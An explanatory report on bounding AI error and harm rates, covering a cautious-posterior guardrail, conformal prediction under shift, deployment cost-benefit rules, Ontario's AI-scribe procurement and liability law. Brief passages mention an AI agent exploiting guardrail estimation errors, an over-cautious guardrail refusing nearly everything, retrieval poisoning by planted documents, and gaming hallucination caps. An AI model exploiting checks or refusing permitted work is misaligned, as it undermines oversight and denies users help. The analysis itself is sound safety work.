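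The argument depends on how unlikely it is that evidence will make the true hypothesis look implausible. Let $\pi$ be its prior probability. By Ville's inequality, which also justifies the betting method for monitoring error rates, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that its posterior never falls to $\delta\pi$ or below. If the system keeps every hypothesis $h$ whose posterior $w_t(h)$ is at least $\delta\pi$, the true one $h^*$ therefore stays on the list, and

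$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,h^*)\le\max_{h:\,w_t(h)\ge\delta\pi}P(\text{harm}\mid x,h)$$

for every context $x$ and at every time $t$. With a prior of 1% for the true hypothesis and $\delta=5\%$, the system would keep all hypotheses with a posterior of at least 0.05%. There can be no more than 2,000 of these, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

This version does not require the examples to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues also prove that when both conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, so the cautious estimate eventually becomes an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

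The bound can be far higher than an ordinary estimate. Suppose three hypotheses about a patient have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that a proposed dose causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 60% under them, respectively. The average probability of harm is about 0.9%, but the cautious bound is 60%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the dose until further evidence, such as a blood test, made the third hypothesis implausible enough to drop. This caution protects the patient if the third hypothesis is true. But a system with thousands of hypotheses might nearly always include one that predicts disaster, and so refuse almost everything.

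Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists excessive caution among six open problems. Three others are how to estimate the posteriors, how to find the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly enough, and how to work with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Developers would also have to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a definite probability, and allow for errors in the estimates, including errors that an AI agent might learn to exploit. The paper's experiments simulated toy problems small enough to calculate the posteriors exactly. The results agreed with the theory but do not show that a neural network could estimate the posteriors well enough for a real guardrail.

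A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that the guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a positive prior probability. If it is missing, the theorem gives no weaker bound. To confirm that it is present, a developer would have to show that the system models the world accurately enough to predict harm. The post argues that, in an open-ended domain, this is the same safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly.

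The objection is persuasive for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything. It is weaker in a narrow setting where people can list the possibilities, such as a device with a known set of faults. The post also notes that the proofs require a countable set of hypotheses, meaning one that could in principle be written as a numbered list. That condition seems less restrictive in practice, because the hypotheses a computer can store form a countable set.

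Bengio expects more computing power to tighten the bound by improving the estimates of the posteriors, but it would not add a hypothesis that the developers had left out. For example, if a manufacturer doubled the strength of a tablet and no hypothesis allowed for the change, the system could calculate every posterior perfectly and still give a low probability of harm for a dangerous dose.

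## What happens to a bound when conditions change

A doubled tablet strength is one of many changes that can invalidate a bound after testing. The table lists the main changes and the assumption each one breaks.

| What changes | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users and questions | Patients start using a tool tested on doctors' questions | New questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones |
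| Facts | A regulator lowers a recommended dose | The right answer to a question stays the same |
| Retrieved documents | A hospital replaces its treatment guidelines | The model gets the same kind of evidence for a given question |
| Model version | A vendor releases an update | One model produces both the calibration answers and the live ones |
| Sampling settings | An engineer lowers the temperature | A given question leads to the same distribution of answers and confidence scores |
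| Users' reactions | Users reword a question until the system answers it | Questions do not depend on what the system did before |

Users' reactions are the least obvious change in conditions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) separates ordinary shift, in which the new distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, from feedback shift, in which it depends on data already collected. Suppose a chatbot can't answer a certain question correctly, and its abstention threshold makes it decline to answer 95% of the ways to phrase that question. A user who tries ten independent phrasings has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false answer.

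### Changed settings

A change of settings can break a guarantee even if the model, the questions and the facts stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this on eight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 12 combinations of four temperatures and three levels of quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory.

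The models chose among listed answers or categories. For each question, conformal prediction produced a shortlist that was supposed to include the right option 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did, averaged over the eight models, when they ran at the lowest precision and temperature.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
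|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, the average stayed within a few points of the target.

Temperature has this effect because it changes the probabilities that the threshold applies to. If each option is a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. A rule that keeps every option above 25% would keep the first two options before the change but only the first after it, so it would lose the right answer if that was the second option. The model's first choice is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Raising the temperature makes shortlists longer and can push reliability above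 the target.

The size of the effect was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, average reliability with mismatched settings ranged from 56.7% for one model to 92.2% for another, with precision fixed at the lowest level and results averaged over the temperatures in use. Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations didn't solve the problem, and gave only 68.6% reliability on MMLU-Pro in the test shown in the table. Calibrating separately for each combination and using the most cautious threshold brought reliability back to the target in nearly every case, but made the shortlists longer. A more elaborate method, which inferred the likely settings from the model's probabilities, kept an average of 4.96 of the five options on the shortlist for one model on CommonsenseQA.

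A threshold on semantic entropy should have a similar weakness, although Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test open-ended answers. If the temperature is lowered, repeated answers to the same question agree more often, so a false answer that the threshold used to reject may now pass.

### Changed models

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained five models on one task after another and kept the old thresholds for the models' shortlists of answers. Across seven sequences of classification tasks, the share of shortlists containing the right answer fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, the share fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy changed by at most three points.

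Another of their examples is weaker than it looks. After one model was trained on an unrelated task, its shortlists for a three-way language task contained the right answer 34% of the time, down from 87%, while its accuracy barely changed. But its accuracy was only 30% before this training, about what guessing would achieve, so it had little room to fall.

Recalculating each task's threshold with 200 labelled examples reduced the average loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5. On the most varied sequence of tasks, one model was still 4.8 points short with 50 examples and 0.6 points short with 1,000. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can run the new model on the old examples without new labels, because the right options stay the same. The developer should not use the same examples to choose between versions.

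Free-text answers usually take more work, because an updated model words its answers differently and makes different claims, which someone has to check. Old labels are a poor substitute for new checks. Chen and colleagues found that a claim filter calibrated on one model's output can miss its target on another's.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer may be able to reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new questions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight $w(x)$ as how common question $x$ is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. For a new question $x$, calibration case $i$ then counts for a share

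$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

of the total. The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the shares of all cases up to that score add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The new question's own share counts as an infinitely high score, because nobody knows its true one.

Suppose a clinic filters claims and wants at least 80% of its answers to be entirely true. It has nine labelled answers. Six concern common conditions and need cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on through 0.6 to remove every false claim. The other three concern rare diseases and need cutoffs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Without weights, the clinic uses the eighth smallest of these nine cutoffs, 0.8.

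Now suppose that rare diseases rise from a third of questions to two-thirds. Each rare-disease case gets a weight of 2 and each other case a weight of 0.5, for a total of 9. A new rare-disease question adds 2, so the cutoff must cover 80% of 11, or 8.8. Cases up to 0.8 have a combined weight of only 7, so the cutoff rises to 0.9. If the new question had a weight of 3, the nine cases would make up only 75% of the total, so no cutoff could reach 80% and the filter would have to delete the whole answer.

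Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. Ordinary conformal prediction, set to 90% reliability, achieved 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. The weighted method achieved 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled cases.

Weighting makes less use of each label. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

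$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the earlier example, 20 of the hospital's 1,000 calibration questions concern rare diseases, compared with half of the questions at the genetics clinic. The weights are 25 for rare-disease questions and about 0.51 for the rest. The effective sample size is only about 78, because half of the total weight falls on 20 questions.

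The method also assumes that the right answer to each question stays the same. After a regulator lowers a dose, a question about that dose looks the same as before, and reweighting it cannot correct its outdated label.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate for text

In the clinic example, each kind of question could be counted, but nearly every real question is worded differently, so a developer can't count how often each one appears before and after a change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighting method needs the ratio between these two frequencies, either exactly or in a good approximation, and that this is difficult to obtain when the input has many dimensions.

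A common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish deployment questions from calibration questions and use its odds as the weight. With equal numbers of each, a question with a predicted 99% chance of coming from deployment gets a weight of 99, and one with a 99.9% chance gets a weight of 999. A tiny error in the predicted probability can therefore change a weight tenfold. If the deployment questions concern a new drug that the calibration set never mentions, there are no relevant cases to weight more heavily.

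In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the problem manageable by using an embedding model to turn each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier estimates the weights from these numbers. They also replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual question can't force the system to keep every option.

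The experiments covered 16 open models, including the Llama 2 family and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. Each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects used one for calibration and the other for testing. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of its 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The new method raised every model's median reliability and made large shortfalls less common, but its shortlists were modestly longer. The gains were largest where the ordinary method had done worst, although some pairs still missed the target.

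Part of the gain may come from extra caution instead of better weights, because using the largest calibration weight raises the threshold whenever a few cases dominate. The theoretical guarantee is 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two domains. A deployer can't calculate that gap without labelled answers from the new domain, so the guarantee isn't usable. Similarity of meaning may also be the wrong measure, since it could treat questions about 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug as nearly identical.

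Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a simpler approach when a few known categories explain the change. If a hospital knows that only the share of rare-disease questions has changed, it can weight questions by that category alone, as in the clinic example. This requires questions within each category to be alike in both places.

### How thresholds perform on unfamiliar questions

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention thresholds on nine changed tasks, with three training runs of each model. They had certified the thresholds on other data, with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers would be wrong. For Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold on the model's highest probability missed the target in 15 of the 27 tests, while a threshold on a score that combined several signs of uncertainty missed it in five. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were five and three.

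For some of these tasks, no confidence threshold could have made the error rate acceptable. On requests from bank customers and on financial news, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full system still answered about 60% of the questions. A retrieval tool might fail similarly if someone deleted the relevant document.

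Adjusting the threshold after each answer may not help either. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) moved systems from one dataset to another in 16 tests with a 10% error target. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 tests, and so did an adaptive method at every setting tried. If the systems had never abstained, they would have been wrong on 40–84% of the new data. A system with a 40% error rate would have to withhold a third of its answers to reach 10%, even if it withheld only wrong ones.

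A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers met the target in all 16 tests by abstaining whenever the evidence was too weak. Kotte proves that if a method gets labels only for the answers it releases, it can guarantee the target under arbitrary change only by never answering. Such a method has to release answers to find out whether they have become unreliable.

### Deliberately chosen questions

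A bound on the average error rate does not protect against someone who chooses questions to make the system fail. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions. A person who finds one question it always gets wrong can ask it repeatedly and get an error rate of 100%. The bound still holds for ordinary users, but this person's questions are not a random sample of the questions ordinary users ask.

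Reweighting can't make a bound hold against an attacker, who can choose questions after studying the system and switch to others when the developer responds. A larger random test doesn't help much either, since a failure too rare to appear in it may still be easy to find by searching. Attackers can also change what the model reads, for example by planting a false document where a retrieval tool will find it. A deployer who expects attacks needs separate tests by people trying to cause failures, and limits on the harm any single answer can do.

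### Recalibration and expiry conditions

A deployer can prevent some changes by fixing the model version, temperature, prompt and document collection. Customers of a hosted model may not control all of these, or even know when the vendor changes the precision of the weights. They can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of questions with known answers every day. If the vendor provides confidence scores, customers should track these as well as accuracy. In one of Shihab and colleagues' experiments, changes in the scores explained 89% of the variation in lost reliability, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy.

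After any change, the deployer has to show again that the error rate is below 1%, which takes at least 299 labelled answers with no errors. At five minutes per answer, this is about 25 hours of work, or 100 hours a year if there are four updates. Separate bounds for three groups of users would take 300 hours a year.

Users and facts change even if the deployer keeps the software the same, so the deployer must also keep labelling a random sample of live cases. Given Kotte's result, this sample should include answers that the system produced but withheld. Alarms that need no labels can usefully supplement this labelling but not replace it. Saeed and colleagues detected 95–99% of changes in how often each category occurred, but these changes did not reduce accuracy. How unusual a question looked barely predicted whether the model would get it wrong.

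Each bound should also have written expiry conditions. A hospital might record that its 1% bound applies when a named model version, run at a stated temperature, answers doctors' questions using the March guidelines. The bound would lapse if any of these changed, if the monitoring alarm went off, or after six months.

Even with these precautions, errors will occur between a change and its detection. Suppose the hospital's system answers 1,000 questions a day and staff spend about 300 hours a year labelling ten of those answers each day. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the betting alarm described earlier needs roughly 130 labelled answers to detect the change. That takes 13 days, in which the system gives about 650 wrong answers. Detecting a rise to only 2% takes about 800 labels, or 80 days, in which the system gives about 1,600 wrong answers. The delay is longer for a fault confined to rare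 diseases, because staff would label only one such question every five days.

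## Deciding whether to deploy

Even a tested and monitored system will make some errors, so a deployer has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A reasonable rule is to deploy if the benefit exceeds an upper estimate of the expected harm plus the cost of checking, after allowing for the harm people would do without the AI. Per use, the rule is

$$B+h_0>U+C.$$

Here $B$ is the benefit, such as staff time saved, and $h_0$ is the expected harm from doing the job the usual way. $U$ is the upper estimate of expected harm with the AI, and $C$ is the cost of checking its output. The deployer can therefore accept harm of at most $B+h_0-C$.

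The value of $h_0$ depends on what the AI replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The software would have to outperform dermatologists if a hospital used it instead of their yearly check-ups, but a lower standard might be enough if it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner. They also ask whether the comparison should be with an average professional or the best one. For this rule, the comparison should be with whoever would otherwise do the work, under their usual time pressure.

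### Using the upper bound

Suppose an assistant drafts replies that staff check and send to customers. Each draft saves $2 and costs 50 cents to check. An error that survives the check costs $200. Without the assistant, staff errors cost an average of 30 cents per reply. The company can therefore accept error costs of up to $2.00 + $0.30 − $0.50 = $1.80 per reply, which is reached when 0.9% of checked replies still contain an error.

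If the company checks 300 replies and finds one error, the observed rate is 0.33% and the expected harm is $0.67, so it would deploy based on the observed rate. But the 95% upper bound is 1.57%, which gives a harm of $3.14, so the assistant fails the rule. Even 300 replies without an error would narrowly fail, with a bound of 0.99% and a harm of $1.99. The company would need 332 error-free replies to deploy.

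This caution can keep a useful assistant from being deployed. If the true error rate were 0.2%, the assistant would be worth $1.40 per reply, but it would have only about a 51% chance of completing 332 replies without an error. When losses are small and reversible, a deployer could reasonably start with the observed rate and a limited release, since live use soon provides more evidence. The case for using the upper bound is strongest when errors do severe or permanent damage.

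### Four uses

The table applies the rule to four uses. The dollar figures are illustrative, and each deployer would need to substitute its own.

| Use | Most harm acceptable | Harm at observed rates | Harm at upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with independent tests, per change | $58 | $5 | $10 |
| Clinical notes with a doctor's review, per note | $14 | $5.30 | $13 |
| Customer service, loose threshold, per answer | $4.50 | $3.00 | $5.20 |
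| Customer service, strict threshold, per answer | $4.50 | $1.00 | $2.90 |
| Unreviewed emergency screening, per message | $1 | $0 | $26 |

**Checked code and proofs.** Suppose 20% of the changes a model makes to a program are faulty, and each good change saves $80 of a programmer's time. The average benefit is then $64 per change. Testing costs $10 per change, while faults in programmers' own code would cost $4 per change, so the acceptable harm is $64 − $10 + $4 = $58. The team plants 100 faults and its tests catch 95, which gives a miss rate of 5% with an upper bound of 10.2%. If each fault that escapes costs $500, the expected harm per change is at most 0.2 × 0.102 × $500, or about $10, which is below the acceptable $58.

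The team hardly needs to know the hallucination rate, because even with the cautious miss rate, the tool would remain worthwhile until about 56% of its changes were faulty. But this holds only if the tests are independent, since a model that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. Natural faults may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

Far more errors are acceptable when a model writes formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every logical step, and it rejects false proofs with very little computation. A model that fails nine times out of ten therefore wastes computing time but does little other harm. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted.

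**Clinical notes.** In the Davis pilot described earlier, doctors found significant errors in 5.3% of AI-drafted notes, with an upper limit of 8.2%. Suppose a draft saves $15 of a doctor's time, review costs $6, and errors in notes that doctors write themselves cost $5 per note. The acceptable harm is then $15 − $6 + $5 = $14 per note. If each significant error that survives review costs an average of $500, drafts with errors at the upper limit satisfy the rule only if doctors miss at most 34% of the significant errors.

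The decision therefore depends on how often doctors miss errors. If a hospital planted errors in 50 notes and its doctors missed ten, the observed miss rate would be 20%, with an upper bound of about 32%, and the hospital could barely justify deployment. The six emergency doctors described earlier had a miss rate of 17%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been 56%, which would raise the harm to $23 per note. A hospital that hasn't measured its own doctors' miss rate doesn't know whether deploying its scribe is justified.

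**Customer service.** Suppose an airline's assistant can pass any question to staff. Each answer it gives saves $3.50 but costs 20 cents to monitor, and a wrong answer costs $150 on average. Staff errors cost $1.20 per answer. The airline can therefore accept harm of up to $4.50 per answer ($3.50 − $0.20 + $1.20), which is an error rate of up to 3% ($4.50 / $150).

On 1,000 labelled questions, a loose confidence threshold produces 600 answers with 12 errors (2%), and a strict one produces 450 answers with three. Because the airline tries two thresholds, it calculates each bound at 97.5% confidence, which gives 3.5% for the loose threshold and 1.9% for the strict one. Both thresholds pass on their observed error rates, but only the strict one passes on its bound. Abstention makes this use acceptable, as long as staff can handle the 55% of questions left unanswered.

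False answers on a few topics may be much more harmful than the average cost of $150 suggests. A false answer about carrying oxygen on board could do far more damage than one about seat selection, so the airline should send questions on dangerous topics to staff regardless of the assistant's confidence.

**Unreviewed screening.** Suppose a hospital receives a million patient messages a year, ten of which describe an emergency, and a missed emergency costs $10 million on average. Nurses now read every message and miss 1% of emergencies, an expected harm of $1 per message. An AI that sends ambulances automatically would save $1 per message in nurses' time. If it raised false alarms on 0.1% of messages, at $1,000 each, they would cancel that saving. The acceptable harm from missed emergencies would then be the same $1 per message, so the AI may miss at most 1% of them.

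No feasible test can justify this use. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 emergencies with no misses, which would take 30 years at ten a year. If the AI caught all ten in the first year, the observed harm would be zero, but the upper bounds would be 26% for the miss rate and $26 per message for the harm. Other hospitals could contribute past emergencies, but these would include only the cases that somebody noticed, and patients elsewhere may describe their symptoms differently.

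The same model could still be useful if it only moved apparent emergencies to the front of the queue and nurses kept reading every message. A missed emergency would then leave the patient no worse off, provided nurses read the remaining messages as promptly and carefully as they do now. The hospital would mainly need to measure false alarms, which it could do within weeks.

### Changing one feature

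A change in how severe or reversible errors are can change the deployment decision, even if the error rate stays the same. If the model's code controlled machinery, and a fault cost $50,000 before anyone could undo it, the upper estimate of harm would rise from $10 to about $1,000 per change. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) similarly allows a strict abstention threshold when software responds to a network attack automatically and a looser one when the model only advises an analyst.

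As the number of uses grows, the cost of testing per use falls, but the total harm from errors rises. If labelling 300 answers takes 25 hours at $100 an hour, the $2,500 cost comes to $5 per use for 500 uses and a quarter of a cent per use for a million. Even with its strict threshold, the airline would still give about 3,000 wrong answers in 450,000. If many of them repeat the same false refund rule, the airline may have to compensate all the affected customers at once.

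When an event is rare, its low base rate makes most alarms false and leaves few real events to test on. Both problems affect the emergency screener. A complete check that takes little effort can compensate for a high error rate, as it does for formal proofs, but nobody can easily confirm that a million messages contain no missed emergency.

### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors and other health workers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them. Of the 530 points a bid could earn, 20 (4%) were for the accuracy of the medical notes and 159 (30%) were for having a presence in Ontario.

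Vendors needed 371 of 530 points, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage. A scribe that scored zero for accuracy could therefore lose up to 139 points on other criteria and still meet the threshold. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor without one would have needed full marks on everything else.

The accuracy test used the same two simulated recordings for every vendor. Medical evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20 approved scribes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen left key details about the patient's mental health out of at least one of the two notes.

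Two recordings are far too few to establish a low error rate. Even if a scribe produced two perfect notes, the 95% upper bound on its share of notes with an error would be 78%. Vendors also generated the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited them. If half of a scribe's notes contained an error, an honest vendor would submit two clean notes 25% of the time. A vendor that made five attempts at each recording and submitted the best could submit two clean notes about 94% of the time. The number of errors that evaluators found suggests that vendors did not take full advantage of this.

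Ontario's safeguard was review by doctors, who were supposed to check the notes under its guidelines, but the scribes did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation, giving accuracy more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights. It agreed to study whether mandatory confirmation was feasible and to set minimum scores in future, though it cited only security and privacy as the reason for the minimums.

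Opinions on the findings differ. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that humans were still part of the process (CP24, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. It also notes that clinicians can buy other tools, so stricter rules for approved vendors would not cover every scribe in use. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the most serious failing was reliance on unverified information that vendors supplied about themselves. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, urge patients to refuse scribes.

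Human review may be an adequate safeguard, but the procurement process did not test it. By the calculation above, the same scribe can be acceptable if doctors miss 20% of significant errors and unacceptable if they miss 50%. A mandatory confirmation button would record that a doctor had accepted responsibility for a note, but not how carefully the doctor had read it. Ontario could learn much more by planting errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many the doctors miss. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, by which time vendors will probably have replaced the models behind many of these scribes.

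### Accuracy rules in Europe

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifetime but doesn't specify a number (European Commission, *Article 15*). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system does its intended job, not the share of its outputs that are correct. Providers choose their own measures and acceptance thresholds, and must justify the measures in technical documents. They must also report accuracy for the relevant groups of people, which could expose a problem like the hospital system's 40% error rate on rare diseases. In most cases, providers assess their own compliance.

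Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that defines "appropriate". They expect the European standard now in preparation to describe how to choose and measure accuracy, but to let providers and, ultimately, regulators decide what level is acceptable. They argue that this is unavoidable because the Act covers so many different uses. For example, the maker of one app claims that it detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. But melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well, and so meet a legal minimum of 99%.

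The accuracy duty does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

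Many language-model products will remain outside the duty. An airline's chatbot would not usually count as high-risk, and a medical product counts only if the law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that these rules are poorly suited to hallucination, partly because the most advanced models do not hallucinate more often than others. The paper concludes that providers of high-risk systems must at least consider hallucinations in their risk management.

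British health guidance is more specific about scribes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. It also requires vendors to meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. These requirements give buyers more assurance than a vendor's unsupported claims, but registration does not set a maximum error rate, and manufacturers can generally certify Class I devices themselves.

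### Liability for a false answer

Courts usually consider individual errors, so a low average error rate may be little defence. In the best-known case, which Li, Yi and Chen (2025) recount in *Beyond Accuracy*, a passenger asked Air Canada's chatbot about special discounts, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for reimbursement after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages.

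Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule appeared elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to trust one page over another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a company can't rely on customers to check a chatbot's answers about company policy.

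A later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, had the opposite result. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, in part because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the output. The cases involved different areas of law, but in both it mattered whether someone had reasonably relied on the falsehood. A warning may therefore protect the maker of a general chatbot better than a company that offers a chatbot to explain its own rules.

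Neither case established an acceptable error rate, nor does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses like the Air Canada passenger's.

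### Contracts and insurance

Contracts often set numerical limits, but usually on compensation rather than errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites data on 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 99% capped liability at a multiple of the fees, and in 96% of those the multiple was one. A customer who paid $50,000 a year and lost $409,000 to an error, the amount in an earlier example, could typically recover no more than $50,000. A deployer should therefore include nearly all of a large loss in $U$, even if the vendor's model caused it.

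Professional services can have stricter rules. German law caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at €1.5 million when the client is an ordinary limited company and €16 million when it is active in the capital markets. Auditors can't lower these caps by contract. An AI vendor with comparable liability would have a much stronger financial reason to prevent severe errors than one that risks only a year's fees.

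Insurers have begun to treat AI errors as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business whose policy includes such an exclusion may have no cover for harm caused by its chatbot. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the insurance company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that could pay if an AI system performed worse than expected, for example if its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

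The number in that policy measures deterioration rather than safety. A system with a steady 5% error rate might never trigger a payment, although it would fail the airline's 3% limit. Before relying on insurance, a deployer needs to know whether it covers ordinary errors or only a decline in performance.

### Legal caps on hallucination

Lu (2025), in *Maximum Hallucination Standards for Domain-Specific Large Language Models*, proposes that regulators set a different maximum hallucination rate for each field, such as medicine or law. The argument resembles the one for minimum energy-efficiency standards. Buyers may underestimate how often a model hallucinates, as they may underestimate the running costs of an inefficient appliance. False information can also harm people who never chose to use the model.

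Let $H$ be a model's hallucination rate and $c(H)$ the cost of developing a model with that rate. Lower rates cost more, and each further reduction costs more than the last. In Lu's model, the best rate for domain $d$ satisfies

$$-c'(H)=\frac{\theta_d}{\alpha_d}+\zeta_d.$$

The left side is the cost of reducing the rate slightly further. On the right, $\theta_d/\alpha_d$ is what fully informed users would pay for that reduction, and $\zeta_d$ is the damage it prevents to other people.

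Suppose development costs $100/H$ dollars per user, where $H$ is the hallucination rate in percent, so a 1% rate costs $100 and a 0.1% rate costs $1,000. The best cap is 5% for a brainstorming tool in which each percentage point causes $4 of harm, and 0.1% for a medical tool in which each point causes $10,000 of harm. Suppose also that $8,000 of the medical harm falls on users, who notice only a quarter of it, and the rest falls on other people. Developers who built what users were willing to pay for would stop at about 0.22%, more than twice the best rate. A cap would correct this without requiring users to understand the risk.

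Lu gives no numerical caps. Setting them would require estimates of costs and damage that nobody yet has for most fields. A cap could also make models more expensive or remove cheap ones that some informed users would prefer. Whether users gain overall depends on how much they value accuracy and how much they underestimated the problem.

Even a separate cap for each field would ignore differences in severity between errors in the same field. Suppose one medical tool hallucinates in 2% of answers, and a tenth of these errors are dangerous. Another hallucinates in 1% of answers, but half of its errors are dangerous. A cap of 1.5% would ban the first tool and allow the second, although the second gives dangerous answers 2.5 times as often. Lu's model can't account for this difference in severity because it assigns the same average damage to every hallucination in a field.

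Developers could also meet a cap without making their products safer. If the rate is per claim, a developer can halve it by adding an obvious truth for every claim already in an answer. If the rate is per question asked, the system can decline to answer all the difficult ones. Lu acknowledges that car and computer makers have responded to regulation in complex ways, which makes the effects of a hallucination standard hard to predict. AI companies already adapt to the tests they face, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of ordinary accuracy tests, which encourage guessing.

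Li and colleagues object more broadly that rules focused on accuracy can create false certainty, because people rely more uncritically on a system that seems authoritative. Lijo's model of reviewers, described earlier, supports part of this concern, since reviewers checked less when errors became rarer and the harm stayed the same. But that result depends on people reviewing the output, so where nobody checks, as with most customer-service answers, fewer errors should mean less harm.

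A regulator could address some of these problems by capping dangerous errors per question asked, requiring products to answer a minimum share of questions, and testing them on questions that developers haven't seen. The cap would still have to be high enough to test. By the rule of three, to enforce a cap of one dangerous error in 10,000 answers, the regulator would need about 30,000 labelled answers with no dangerous errors for each product, and a fresh set after each major update.
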